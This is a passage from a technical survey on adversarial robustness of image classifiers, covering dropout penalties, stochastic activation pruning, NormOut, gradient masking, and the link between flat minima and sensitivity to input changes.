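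The proof does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. However, the worst-case changes it covers are still much smaller than the random noise. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 14, but the guarantee covers changes of length 0.95 at most. The network also has to classify very noisy images correctly, so designers train it on such images. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single pass through the network.

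The guarantee is harder to use in the maximum norm. A change of 8/255 to every colour value has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so with σ = 0.5 the guarantee would cover it only if the network gave the same label to about 99.98% of noisy copies.

Noise on hidden units or weights does not give such a guarantee by itself. For hidden units, the same argument proves robustness within a radius in the space of activations. To convert this into a radius for input changes, a designer must also bound how far a change to the input can move those activations, because noise in later layers does not control that sensitivity. PNI and Adv-BNN offer no bound of this kind, so the evidence for their robustness depends on the strength of the attacks used to test them.

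## Dropout as a sensitivity penalty

Dropout, the best-known kind of noise on hidden units, sets the activations of a random selection of units to zero at every training step. After training, all the units normally stay on. Designers use dropout to reduce overfitting, where a network does much better on its training data than on new data. Each unit has to be useful whichever other units are missing, so the network cannot depend on a few of them acting together. Like other noise, dropout on average penalises the sensitivity of the output to each unit, but its penalty gives more weight to more active units.

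### From dropped units to a penalty

Let p be the probability of keeping a unit. If dropout only removed units, the next layer would receive smaller sums during training than afterwards. Dropout therefore also divides the surviving activations by p, so that an activation h becomes

h/p with probability p, or 0 with probability 1 − p

The average is still h, and the average squared change is

p · (h/p − h)² + (1 − p) · h² = h² · (1 − p)/p

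Because dropout treats each unit independently, the second-order expansion from the previous section gives the penalty

R = (1 − p)/(2p) · Σ hₖ² · ∂²L/∂hₖ²  (sum over the units k)

The factor in front is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and only 0.056 when p = 0.9.

Take two units with activations 2 and 0.5 and output weights 0.5 and 2, trained with the squared error L = ½(s − t)², where s is the score and t the target. The second derivative of L with respect to an activation is the square of its output weight, here 0.25 and 4. With p = 0.5 the penalty is

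R = 0.5 · (2² · 0.25 + 0.5² · 4) = 1

Counting the cases gives the same answer. Each unit normally adds 1 to the score, and with dropout it adds either 0 or 2, so the four equally likely scores are 0, 2, 2 and 4. If the target is 2, the losses are 2, 0, 0 and 2. Their average is 1, compared with a loss of 0 without dropout.

The match is exact because the squared error's derivatives beyond the second are zero. Zhang and Xu (2022) prove it in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout* for networks of any depth with dropout on the last hidden layer. For other losses the formula is an approximation, but it can be close even though removing a whole activation is not a small change. In the two-input network from the first section, with the cross-entropy loss and p = 0.5, the formula gives an average increase in the loss of 0.124, and the true value is 0.115.

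### Linear models and rare features

In a linear model there are no hidden units, so dropout removes input features instead. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out the penalty for such models. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels, it is approximately

R = (1 − p)/(2p) · Σ q(1 − q) · xⱼ² · βⱼ²  (sum over training examples and features j)

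where βⱼ is the weight of feature j and q is the predicted probability of one of the labels. In linear regression the factor q(1 − q) disappears and the formula is exact. Dropout is then the same as weight decay applied after scaling every feature to the same overall size. In logistic regression the scaling also depends on how sharply the loss curves with each weight. Wager and colleagues found the approximation generally accurate, though somewhat too high for uncertain predictions and too low for very confident ones.

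Dropout differs most from weight decay in its treatment of rare features. If a feature is zero in an example, removing it changes nothing, so the example adds nothing to the penalty on its weight. A rare feature can therefore have a large weight and add little to the penalty, as long as the model is confident whenever the feature appears. Wager and colleagues simulated 50 informative features, each present in 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative ones that were always present. On test examples with at least one informative feature, dropout reached 73% accuracy and weight decay 66%.

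Dropout's light penalty on the weights of rare features is useful for classifying documents, where one unusual word can be enough to identify the class. It looks like a weakness for robustness, because an attacker can insert the unusual word, or brighten a pixel that is black in nearly all the training images, and exploit a weight that dropout hardly penalised.

### The average and the scatter

The penalty describes the loss averaged over all possible draws of the dropout mask, whereas a training step uses just one draw. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) separates the explicit effect, which is the change in the average loss, from the implicit effect, which comes from the random variation between steps.

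Wei and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of language model, and averaged the loss over k dropout draws at every step. Training minimises the same average loss for every k, but a larger k makes the updates less noisy. Predictions on held-out text became clearly worse as k grew, which would not happen if only the penalty mattered. Even with k = 32, though, the network overfitted less than one without dropout. When they averaged over four draws and added artificial noise to the updates to replace the noise lost by averaging, the network did as well as with ordinary dropout. An explicit penalty therefore reproduces only part of what dropout does, at least in language models.

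For the explicit part, Wei and colleagues simplified the second derivative in R by dropping a term that can be negative. They kept the squared sensitivity of the outputs to each unit, multiplied by the unit's squared activation. With cross-entropy, the penalty gives confident predictions less weight, as in the noise penalties of the previous section, and this weighting was important for performance on text.

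Dropout also has a connection with the weights. When the network has a single score, an output weight wₖ and the activation hₖ enter it only as the product wₖhₖ, so

hₖ² · ∂²L/∂hₖ² = wₖ² · ∂²L/∂wₖ²

Dropout on the last hidden layer thus penalises the curvature of the loss with respect to the output weights, and so favours flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little. When Zhang and Xu moved the weights of trained networks in a random direction, the loss rose less in networks trained with dropout than in those trained without it. Their analysis contains a second term, which penalises the squared gradient of the loss and grows with the size of the training steps. That term targets flatness more directly, but R contributed more to flatness.

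They also checked R by using it in place of dropout. Small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits reached just over 88% test accuracy with either R or dropout, and 79% with neither.

### What an attacker can still change

Like other penalties on unit-to-output sensitivity, R does not depend on how far a change to the input can move the activations. Suppose the first hidden unit of the two-input network computes ReLU(22x₁ − 31x₂) instead of ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). At x = (0.6, 0.4) its activation is still 0.8, so the score and the dropout penalty do not change. But the sensitivities of the score to the two inputs grow from 3 and −4 to 23 and −34. An attacker can now flip the label by moving each input by just over 0.0035, which is less than one brightness step, compared with almost 0.029 for the original network.

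A real network has less freedom than this, because its first layer has to produce suitable activations for thousands of training images at once. But with 3,072 pixel values, there are probably many directions in which those images hardly differ, and dropout on later layers does nothing to limit sensitivity along them. Applying dropout in every layer makes the penalty cover more of the steps from input to output. With dropout on the input itself, the penalty also includes the sensitivity to each pixel, but multiplied by the pixel's squared brightness, so sensitivity to black pixels is not penalised.

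Training can also reduce the penalty by duplicating units. Suppose two identical copies, each with half the output weight, replace each unit in the example with activations 2 and 0.5. The network computes the same function, but each copy contributes 0.5 to the score, and the penalty falls from 1 to 0.5. With a hundred copies of each unit, it falls to 0.01. The copies respond to the input in the same way, so an attack moves them together and works as well as before.

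Zhang and Xu found that dropout makes the incoming weights of hidden units cluster around a few shared directions. They regard this as a benefit, because such a network behaves like a smaller, simpler one and may do better on new data. But the clustering gives no protection against an attacker who perturbs the units' inputs along one of the shared directions.

### Ordinary dropout under attack

Experiments consistently show that ordinary dropout, switched off after training, does not make image classifiers robust. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Robustness and Generalization of Deep Neural Network*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with dropout, several of its variants and other common methods against overfitting. They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD, C&W, Square and AutoAttack, with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 16/255. The training methods all gave much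 the same robust accuracy, and Yang and colleagues concluded that none improved robustness.

The similar results are unlikely to mean that every method helped equally, because dropout did not improve robustness in a direct comparison. Singh (2023), in *Synaptic Failure is a Flat Minima Optimizer*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with and without dropout. Dropout raised clean accuracy from 90.1% to 91.3%, but accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 8/255 was 4.8% without dropout and 3.5% with it. Both networks fell to 0% under the Square attack.

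Yang and colleagues developed a dropout method that drops units several times in each training step and penalises the resulting partial networks for agreeing about which wrong labels are likely. On CIFAR-10 it kept 61.9% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, which they considered comparable to adversarial training. They also reported clear gains over other dropout methods under PGD and Square, but not under AutoAttack, the strongest test they ran. Because the gains depend on the attack, they are weak evidence that adversarial examples have disappeared.

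### Dropping units at test time

Dropout can also stay on after training, as a defence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, on CIFAR-10 with dropout in one late layer. PGD worked almost as well as it did without the defence, even though the attack was not adapted to randomness. Averaged over several budgets, it failed on 29.2% of images with no defence, 29.6% when dropout removed 10% or 30% of the units, and 32.6% when dropout removed 70%.

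Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) chooses the units less evenly. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, designed it for networks that have already been trained in the ordinary way. In each layer, SAP repeatedly draws units at random, with probability proportional to the size of their activations. It keeps the units drawn at least once and divides their activations by their probability of being kept. If there are as many draws as units, SAP keeps a unit of average activation about 63% of the time, a unit with three times the average 95% of the time, and a unit with a hundredth of the average only 1% of the time. Because the most active units usually remain, the network needs no retraining.

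Dhillon and colleagues presented SAP as a move in a game in which the defender benefits from being unpredictable. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network whose clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 83.3% when they switched SAP on. Against a single gradient step, with the gradient averaged over 100 draws, SAP added 12 to 16 points of accuracy at budgets of 1, 2 and 4 brightness steps. They also ran an iterative attack that averaged ten draws at every step:

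| Budget (brightness steps) | No defence (%) | SAP, attacked directly (%) | SAP, examples from the undefended network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

These figures were already a sign of gradient masking, because an attacker who ignored SAP and attacked the undefended network did far more damage than one who attacked SAP directly. Dhillon and colleagues correctly attributed this to iterative attacks on SAP being noisier, but that means the 76.7% measured the attack's difficulties rather than the network's robustness. The attack was also weak, taking only one step per unit of budget, which helps explain why even the undefended network kept 31%.

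Ordinary dropout gave no such advantage, whether it was on or off at test time. Dhillon and colleagues suspected that training with dropout makes a network respond in much the same way whichever units are missing. Adding Gaussian noise to the trained network's weights or activations did not help either, and the researchers did not establish why SAP worked when the other methods did not.

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues reported breaking SAP by averaging ten gradients per step. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) withdrew that result. The attack had targeted a faulty re-implementation that weakened SAP, and it did not work against a correct version. A different attack reduced the correct version's accuracy to 0.1% by using BPDA to follow, in effect, the gradients of the network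 without SAP.

The correction matters for testing such defences because averaging gradients is not always enough. One likely reason is the rescaling. When a unit with a 1% chance of survival is kept, SAP multiplies its activation by 100, and the gradient through it grows by a similar factor. An average over ten draws misses the unit about nine times out of ten and otherwise greatly overstates its influence. An attacker can instead use the gradient of the undefended network, which does not vary between draws. Wang and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that dropout and similar defences all randomise one fixed network, which can be used to guide an attack.

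Dhillon and colleagues also came closest to testing dropout inside adversarial training when they applied SAP to an adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.1%. Robust accuracy was about the same at small budgets and almost eight points higher at 16 and 32 brightness steps. But they again used a single-step attack on a network with random gradients, so the gain may come entirely from gradient masking.

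### NormOut

SAP makes survival depend on activation after training. NormOut, the method in Singh's thesis, does so during training and leaves every unit on at test time. The idea comes from synapses, the connections between neurons in the brain, which sometimes fail to pass on a signal, the weaker ones more often. In NormOut, a unit's keep probability is its activation divided by a maximum. One version takes the maximum over all units in the layer, another over the same unit's activations for all images in the batch, and a third over both. A softer version uses

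keep probability = exp((h − maximum)/T)

where a higher temperature T brings all the probabilities closer to 1.

Singh replaced the two dropout layers in a CIFAR-10 network with these versions and attacked the resulting networks at 8/255. The Fisher–Rao norm measures sharpness and does not change when the weights are rescaled without altering the function. A lower value indicates a flatter minimum.

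| Training | Fisher–Rao norm | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | Targeted PGD (%) | Square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.8 | 90.1 | 13.2 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 0 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 7.7 | 91.3 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 0 |
| NormOut, maximum over batch | 90.6 | 90.2 | 30.9 | 7.4 | 12.3 | 0 |
| NormOut, maximum over layer | 117.8 | 90.1 | 56.3 | 36.3 | 14.2 | 0 |
| NormOut, maximum over both | 175.4 | 91.1 | 89.1 | 84.8 | 16.2 | 0 |
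| Softer NormOut over batch, T = 100 | 4.2 | 92.6 | 22.2 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 0 |

The softer version reached a flatter minimum than dropout and had the best clean accuracy. The accuracy gain may be luck, because temperatures of 50 and 150 both gave 91.0%. It is also unclear whether the link to activation caused the flatness. The largest activations in these layers were typically about 29, so at T = 100 the keep probability rarely fell below 75%. A fairer comparison would have been dropout with a similarly high keep probability, which Singh did not report.

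Flatness did not make the networks robust here. The flattest network had 5.6% accuracy under PGD, hardly more than the network without dropout, and 0% under Square. The 5.6% is doubtful, since the thesis gives identical attack results for temperatures of 25, 50 and 100, perhaps through a copying error.

With the maximum over both layer and batch, the network appeared almost immune to PGD, but the Square attack reduced its accuracy from 91.1% to 0%. This is extreme gradient masking in a method that nobody had designed as a defence, and Singh considered it a new kind. NormOut was off during the attacks, so random gradients could not have caused it, and the high Fisher–Rao norm seemed to rule out a flat loss. The thesis suggests instead that the loss curves so sharply that every step leads the attack into a maze of other steep directions.

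Overconfidence would explain the same results more simply. This network's loss on test images rose during training even though it classified 91.1% of them correctly, which suggests it was extremely confident in its mistakes. If it was just as confident when it was right, the cross-entropy gradient would almost vanish on the images an attacker starts from, and FGSM and PGD would fail. Targeted PGD would still work, because the loss for a wrong label has a large gradient when that label's probability is close to zero. Targeted PGD did reduce accuracy to 16.2%.

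The high Fisher–Rao norm also fits this explanation. The norm averages, over images, the squared rate at which the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion. A few confidently misclassified images can make that average very large even when the gradients on all the other images are close to zero. The training method may have contributed to this confidence. Singh's formulas for NormOut omit dropout's division by the keep probability. Without it, the logits could be much larger at test time, when every unit is on, than in training. Repeating the PGD attack with the logits divided by a constant would show whether overconfidence or curvature was the cause.

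## When insensitivity to weight changes limits the effect of input changes

Singh's flattest network was hardly more robust than one trained without dropout, despite a good mathematical reason to expect flatness to help. In a layer that multiplies its input by weights, every change to the input has the same effect as some change to the weights. If small weight changes barely affect the loss, an attacker's input changes may therefore barely affect it either. Whether this holds depends on the size of the weights, the loss function and the network's confidence.

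### Every input change has a matching weight change

Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights, so that the layer computes Wx before its nonlinear function. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the layer computes

W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ

If someone instead adds U to the weights and leaves the input alone, it computes Wx + Ux. The two results are the same whenever Ux = Wδ. Many choices of U satisfy this, and Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022), in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization*, derived the smallest:

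U = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

Here xᵀ is x written as a row. The size of U, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖.

In the two-input network from the first section, changing the first-layer weights from 2, −1, −1 and 3 to about 1.90, −1.07, −0.86 and 3.09 has the same effect as the attack. This change has size 0.21, which is smaller than the equivalent change given in that section, which altered only two weights and had size 0.34.

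For images, the weight change needed to match the effect of an input change is often very small. An image whose colour values are all 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 28. If the first layer stretches its input at most fourfold, a weight change of size 0.07 can match any attack within the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5.

The identity also holds in later layers, with the incoming activations in place of x. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) proves a version for any layer, and *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) treats flatness as robustness to changes in hidden features. However, an attack on the input passes through the earlier layers before it reaches those features, and those layers may magnify it.

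Feng and colleagues studied ordinary test images rather than adversarial ones, treating each as an altered version of the nearest training image with the same label. They split the rise in loss from the training image to the test image into contributions from different directions in weight space. Each contribution was the sharpness in that direction multiplied by the typical size of the matching weight changes, which grew with the weights.

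The matching change U also differs from image to image. An attacker can choose a new δ for each image, but a single change to the weights affects all images at once and may raise the loss on some while lowering it on others. The average loss can therefore stay flat even when the loss on individual images changes steeply.

### A bound on the input gradient

The same identity links the two gradients. Let g be the derivatives of the score s with respect to the sums Wx. The chain rule gives

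‖∇_W s‖ = ‖g‖ · ‖x‖

‖∇ₓs‖ = ‖Wᵀg‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖g‖

where ‖W‖, the spectral norm, is W's largest stretching factor. Combining the two lines eliminates g:

‖∇ₓs‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖∇_W s‖ / ‖x‖

If the first layer has norm 4, its weight gradient has length 0.5 and the input has length 10, the input gradient has length at most 4 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.2. To first order, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 can then move the score by at most 0.1. The bound can be quite tight, as in the two-input network, where it is 5.12 and the true value is 5.

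A small weight gradient does not by itself limit the effect of input changes. At x = (0.6, 0.4), the altered network from the section on dropout, with ReLU(22x₁ − 31x₂) as its first hidden unit, is exactly as sensitive to every weight as the original but eight times as sensitive to the input. Only the norm of the first layer reflects the difference, rising from 3.6 to 38.

### Flat minima and smooth functions

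Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, applied this bound to a whole training set. They assumed a squared-error loss and a network that fits every training target exactly. The second derivatives of a squared error have two parts, one made of squared gradients and one multiplied by the error. With an exact fit the second part is zero, so the trace of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights, is

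Tr(H) = average of ‖∇_θ s‖²

A small trace means a flat minimum. Since the gradient for the first layer is part of the gradient for all the weights,

average of ‖∇ₓs‖² ≤ ‖W₁‖² · Tr(H) / (smallest ‖x‖)²

where W₁ is the first-layer weight matrix. A flat minimum with moderate first-layer weights therefore guarantees a small average input gradient at the training images.

Ma and Ying also measured both gradients in networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that they rose and fell together. Both were smaller when training used a high learning rate (large steps) and small batches. According to the theory, this is because large, noisy steps overshoot near a sharp minimum, so training cannot settle there.

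Ma and Ying ruled out a steep rise near the training images by assuming that small changes to the weights can increase the weight gradients only by a limited factor. This assumption largely excludes the networks a defender has most reason to worry about, those that are flat at the training images and steep a short distance away.

The resulting robustness bound is also very loose. Its simplest version contains the factor 2√(nw/η), where n is the number of training examples, w the number of weights and η the learning rate. With 50,000 examples, a million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, this factor exceeds a million. Stronger assumptions about stability reduce this factor. Ma and Ying's experiments measured gradients, not accuracy under attack, so they support the link between the two sensitivities more strongly than they support the claim about robustness.

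### Rescaling changes the flatness but not the function

In a ReLU network, we can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any output. The first layer's weight gradient falls tenfold because changes to its weights now pass through smaller weights in the next layer. The next layer's gradient rises tenfold because its incoming activations are larger. The table continues the example above for a two-layer network, assuming the second layer's gradient was also 0.5.

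| Quantity | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the first layer | 4 | 40 |
| First-layer weight gradient | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Second-layer weight gradient | 0.5 | 5 |
| Sum of squared weight gradients | 0.5 | 25 |
| Input-gradient bound from the first layer alone | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Input-gradient bound from both layers' gradients | 0.28 | 20 |

The first-layer bound stays the same because the two changes in it cancel out. The bound based on the flatness of the whole network becomes seventy times looser, even though the function under attack is the same.

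Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used such rescalings to criticise the belief that flat minima do better on new data. They proved that rescaling the weights can make any minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp, provided the second derivatives there are not all zero. Under another common definition, which measures flatness by the volume of the region where the loss stays low, every minimum is infinitely flat. Because rescaling does not change the network's function, the objection applies equally to robustness.

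Rescaling can make a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp but, as with the penalty from weight noise, not usually arbitrarily flat. A low trace could therefore be informative even when a high one is not. But Dinh and colleagues also considered weight normalisation, which stores the direction of each weight vector separately from its length. The vector that stores the direction can be made ten times longer without changing the function, and the loss then becomes ten times less sensitive to it. Even extreme flatness may therefore be uninformative in such a network.

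Ma and Ying replied that ordinary training does not produce badly unbalanced layers. With very small training steps, a quantity that compares the weights of neighbouring ReLU layers stays constant, so one layer cannot grow alone. In their Fashion-MNIST network, the norm of the first layer rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over 20,000 steps and was 2.27 after 50,000. This is a fair defence of using flatness to describe ordinarily trained networks, but it gives less reassurance about penalising the weight sensitivity of a single layer, because training could reduce that penalty by moving scale from one layer to another.

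Another response is to define flatness so that rescaling cannot affect it. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all weight settings that differ only by rescaling as a single point, and measures flatness in the space of those points. Ma and Ying's bound still holds there, with an additional constant that depends on how one measures distance in the new space. Miyagawa also proves that, where training is stable in a certain sense, the new trace is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. For batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, this limit is 2,560. The proofs still require squared error and an exact fit, but most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which no finite weights can reduce to zero.

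### Relative sharpness

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, developed a theory for cross-entropy. They split a classifier into a feature extractor φ, which comprises all layers but the last, and a last layer with weights w, which turns the features into logits. Their measure is relative sharpness:

κ = ‖w‖² · Tr(H)

where H now contains only the second derivatives with respect to w. The factor ‖w‖² cancels the effect of moving scale between the features and the last layer. For a single image the measure has a simple form,

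κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)  (sum over the labels j)

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of label j. Relative sharpness therefore combines the size of the weights, the size of the features and the network's uncertainty. With two labels, weights of norm 2 and features of length 3, it is 18 when both labels have probability 0.5, and 6.5 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so κ is the same whether the label with probability 0.9 is right or wrong.

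To connect κ with attacks, Walter and colleagues assume that an input change of length δ moves the features by at most Lδ, and that the features have length at least r. By the weight-input identity, the effect on the logits is the same as that of a relative weight change of size Δ, at most Lδ/r. A Taylor expansion then gives

rise in loss ≤ Δ · ‖w‖ · ‖∇_w L‖ + ½Δ² · κ + a term in Δ³

where ∇_w L is the gradient of the loss. At a minimum, they argue, the first term disappears. What remains grows only with the square and cube of the attack's size, and solving for δ gives a radius within which the loss cannot rise by more than a chosen tolerance τ. Where the squared term dominates, the radius is (r/L)·√(2τ/κ), so a flatter network would tolerate larger attacks. The preprint has cube roots in place of this square root, because its derivation divides a cubic equation incorrectly.

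In the version they presented at ICLR in 2026, Walter and colleagues summarise the conclusion as "local but not global adversarial robustness". They intended the bound to explain how flatness and robustness are related, not as a practical guarantee.

### Confidence as a source of flatness

Walter and colleagues varied sharpness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor k. This multiplies all the logits by k, which makes the network more confident. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, k = 5 raises the larger probability to 0.99998. The weight norm grows fivefold, but the uncertainty shrinks much faster, so κ falls from 6.5 to 0.03. In ReLU networks, the curvature of the loss with respect to earlier layers also originates in the last layer, so the rest of the network becomes flatter too.

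Walter and colleagues then attacked a CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 0% at k = 1, and at k = 100 it was 93%, the same as clean accuracy. But every adversarial example built at k = 1 also fooled the scaled networks, because scaling the logits doesn't change the predicted labels. True robust accuracy is therefore the same for every k. The researchers acknowledge that the flatter network only left PGD without usable gradients, much as saturation had.

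Removing rescaling symmetries does not solve this problem. Those symmetries leave the whole function unchanged, whereas scaling the logits preserves the predicted labels but changes the probabilities. Training alone can scale the logits. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) notes that in linear models trained with cross-entropy on separable data, the weights keep growing, the second derivatives tend to zero and the classifier becomes arbitrarily confident.

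In another experiment, Walter and colleagues measured the loss along weak attacks with a Euclidean length of at most 0.025. The loss rose gradually in the original network, but with a large k it stayed almost constant at first and then rose suddenly, so each image seemed to lie in a flat basin. They found wider basins around images with lower sharpness, though this link was weaker on CIFAR-100.

The logits explain the basins. For large k, the cross-entropy loss is close to

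k · max(0, largest wrong logit − correct logit)

which is zero up to the boundary between two labels and steep beyond it. Scaling therefore flattens the loss right up to the boundary. The link between sharpness and basin width may still be useful, since it suggests that images the network classifies more confidently tend to lie further from a boundary.

Scaling also reveals an error in the preprint's bound. At an adversarial example, the loss grows roughly in proportion to k. On the other side of the inequality, the first two terms tend to zero and the cubic term, as stated, does not depend on k. The inequality therefore fails once k is large enough. The cubic term should contain a factor of ‖w‖³, which the derivation omits. The claim that the safe radius approaches a fixed positive value as κ goes to zero depends on this omission.

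### Attacks that end in flat regions

Flatness can also be high where the network is wrong. In an earlier study, *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) tracked relative sharpness during PGD attacks on four CIFAR-10 architectures. It rose until around the third step, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The closed form explains this pattern, because κ is large near the boundary, where the network is uncertain. Beyond the boundary, the network becomes confident in a wrong label, and κ is as small as it would be for an equally confident correct answer.

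On CIFAR-100, the clean images were already in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks again ended in flat ones. Adversarial training moved the flat regions further away. Attacks took longer to reach them when training used a larger budget, although stronger attacks often still reached them.

In the later paper, Walter and colleagues report that a simple threshold on sharpness distinguished clean CIFAR-10 images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy, a result they call preliminary. An attacker who knew about the threshold could stop the attack at a point where the sharpness was typical of clean images, so the detector would need to be tested against attacks designed to evade it.

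### The missing first-order term

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (September 2026), Opazo raises a more basic objection to Walter and colleagues' derivation, which drops the gradient term because the network is at a minimum. Training minimises the average loss, so only the average gradient is zero there. The gradients for individual examples can still be large and cancel one another.

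Opazo's counterexample has two labels, 0 and 1, and a single input number, x, that also serves as the feature. The training set contains three examples, all with x = 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The average loss is lowest when the network gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, which the last-layer weights 0 and log 2 achieve. The derivative of the loss with respect to the second weight is −1/3 for each example with label 1 and 2/3 for the example with label 0. The three derivatives add up to zero even though each is nonzero.

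Now an attacker lowers x from 1 to 0.99. For an example with label 1, the loss rises by

log(1 + 2⁻⁰·⁹⁹) − log(1 + 2⁻¹) = 0.00232

The published bound limits the rise to 0.000011, less than a two-hundredth of the true figure. Nearly all of the difference comes from the missing term, since the slope of the loss at x = 1 is −0.231 and decreasing x by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.00231. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the bound implies that attacks up to size 0.030 are safe, but this attack of size 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

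The problem is general, although three identical inputs with contradictory labels are an unusual training set. With cross-entropy and finite weights, the gradient for an example with nonzero features is never exactly zero. High confidence does not make the missing gradient term negligible either. With two labels, the gradient term and the squared term both shrink in proportion to the probability of the wrong label, so their ratio hardly changes. For small enough attacks, the gradient term is always larger than the squared term.

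Opazo then tested five CIFAR-10 networks on 2,048 test images each. He moved the features in the direction that raised the loss fastest and compared the actual rise with the squared term ½Δ²κ. The ratios below are medians.

| Size of the change relative to the features | Actual rise above the squared term (% of cases) | Missing term ÷ squared term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100 | 1,060 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10.6 |
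| 0.003 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 98.3 | 1.06 |

With a loss tolerance of 0.1, a radius computed from the squared term alone was unsafe in 24% of cases, so the omitted term matters in ordinary trained networks. The changes were made to the features, so these figures do not measure robust accuracy.

A second objection is that κ can change even when the network's probabilities do not. Adding the same vector to every label's weights adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes ‖w‖² and can make κ arbitrarily large. Even the standard convention of setting one label's weights to zero doubles κ on average, compared with weights centred around their mean. The radius is therefore partly arbitrary, though this does not make it unsafe, because a larger κ gives a smaller radius. In ordinary trained CIFAR-10 networks the effect was small, about 10% to 12% before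 weight decay reduced it further.

Walter and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. The counterexample refutes the radius as stated and is simple enough to check by hand.

### What remains of the local claim

Opazo's repair keeps the gradient term. If h is the feature vector, d a change to it, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, then

L(h + d) − L(h) ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖d‖ + D² · ‖d‖² / 8

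where D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two labels. The second term is valid because the curvature of the loss in any direction is the variance of the labels' weights in that direction, and a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range. Adding a common vector to all the weights changes neither g nor D. In the counterexample, the new bound on the rise is 0.002317, just above the true 0.002316. The safe radius for a tolerance of 0.0001 shrinks from 0.030 to 0.0004.

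On the CIFAR-10 networks, the repaired bound held in every case. It was typically 4% above the actual rise in loss for the smallest feature changes, but 38 times the actual rise for changes of 1%. So small feature changes still cannot raise the loss much when both the slope and the possible curvature are small. Flatness provides only part of this guarantee, and the slope matters most for the smallest changes.

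For the predicted label, a defender does not need curvature at all. The last layer is linear, so (leaving aside any limits on which features can occur) the smallest feature change that makes a wrong label j overtake the correct label y has length

(z_y − z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

where z_y and z_j are the logits and w_y and w_j the labels' weight vectors. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the top and bottom by 100 and leaves this distance alone, as a measure of robustness should. Dividing the smallest such distance by L gives a valid radius for input changes.

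Both this radius and Opazo's depend on L, the largest factor by which the feature extractor magnifies an input change. A useful value of L is hard to compute for a deep network, and the flatness of the last layer gives no information about it. Walter and colleagues had themselves concluded in 2024 that flatness must go together with a small L.

Their measurements suggest that this factor matters more than flatness. An adversarially trained network had basins like an ordinary network's, but at attack sizes about twenty times as large. Yet the trace of its Hessian was about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network, so the more robust network was slightly sharper. Walter and colleagues attribute this to its lower confidence. *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, by contrast, cites earlier work in which robust networks had lower curvature in weight space. Differences in confidence could bias such comparisons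 in either direction, so a fair test would first scale the networks' logits to give them similar confidence.

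## Training methods that penalise sensitivity to weight changes

The proofs in the previous section concern networks that already lie in flat regions. Training can also move a network towards such regions by penalising how strongly the output or the loss reacts to changes in the weights. Researchers first used such penalties to improve accuracy on new data, and only much later checked whether the resulting networks also resist adversarial inputs.

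### Flat minimum search

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, searched for large regions of weight space in which the network's output hardly changes. Rounding the weights coarsely in such a region has little effect on the output, so the network can be described in fewer bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber expected such simple networks to overfit less.

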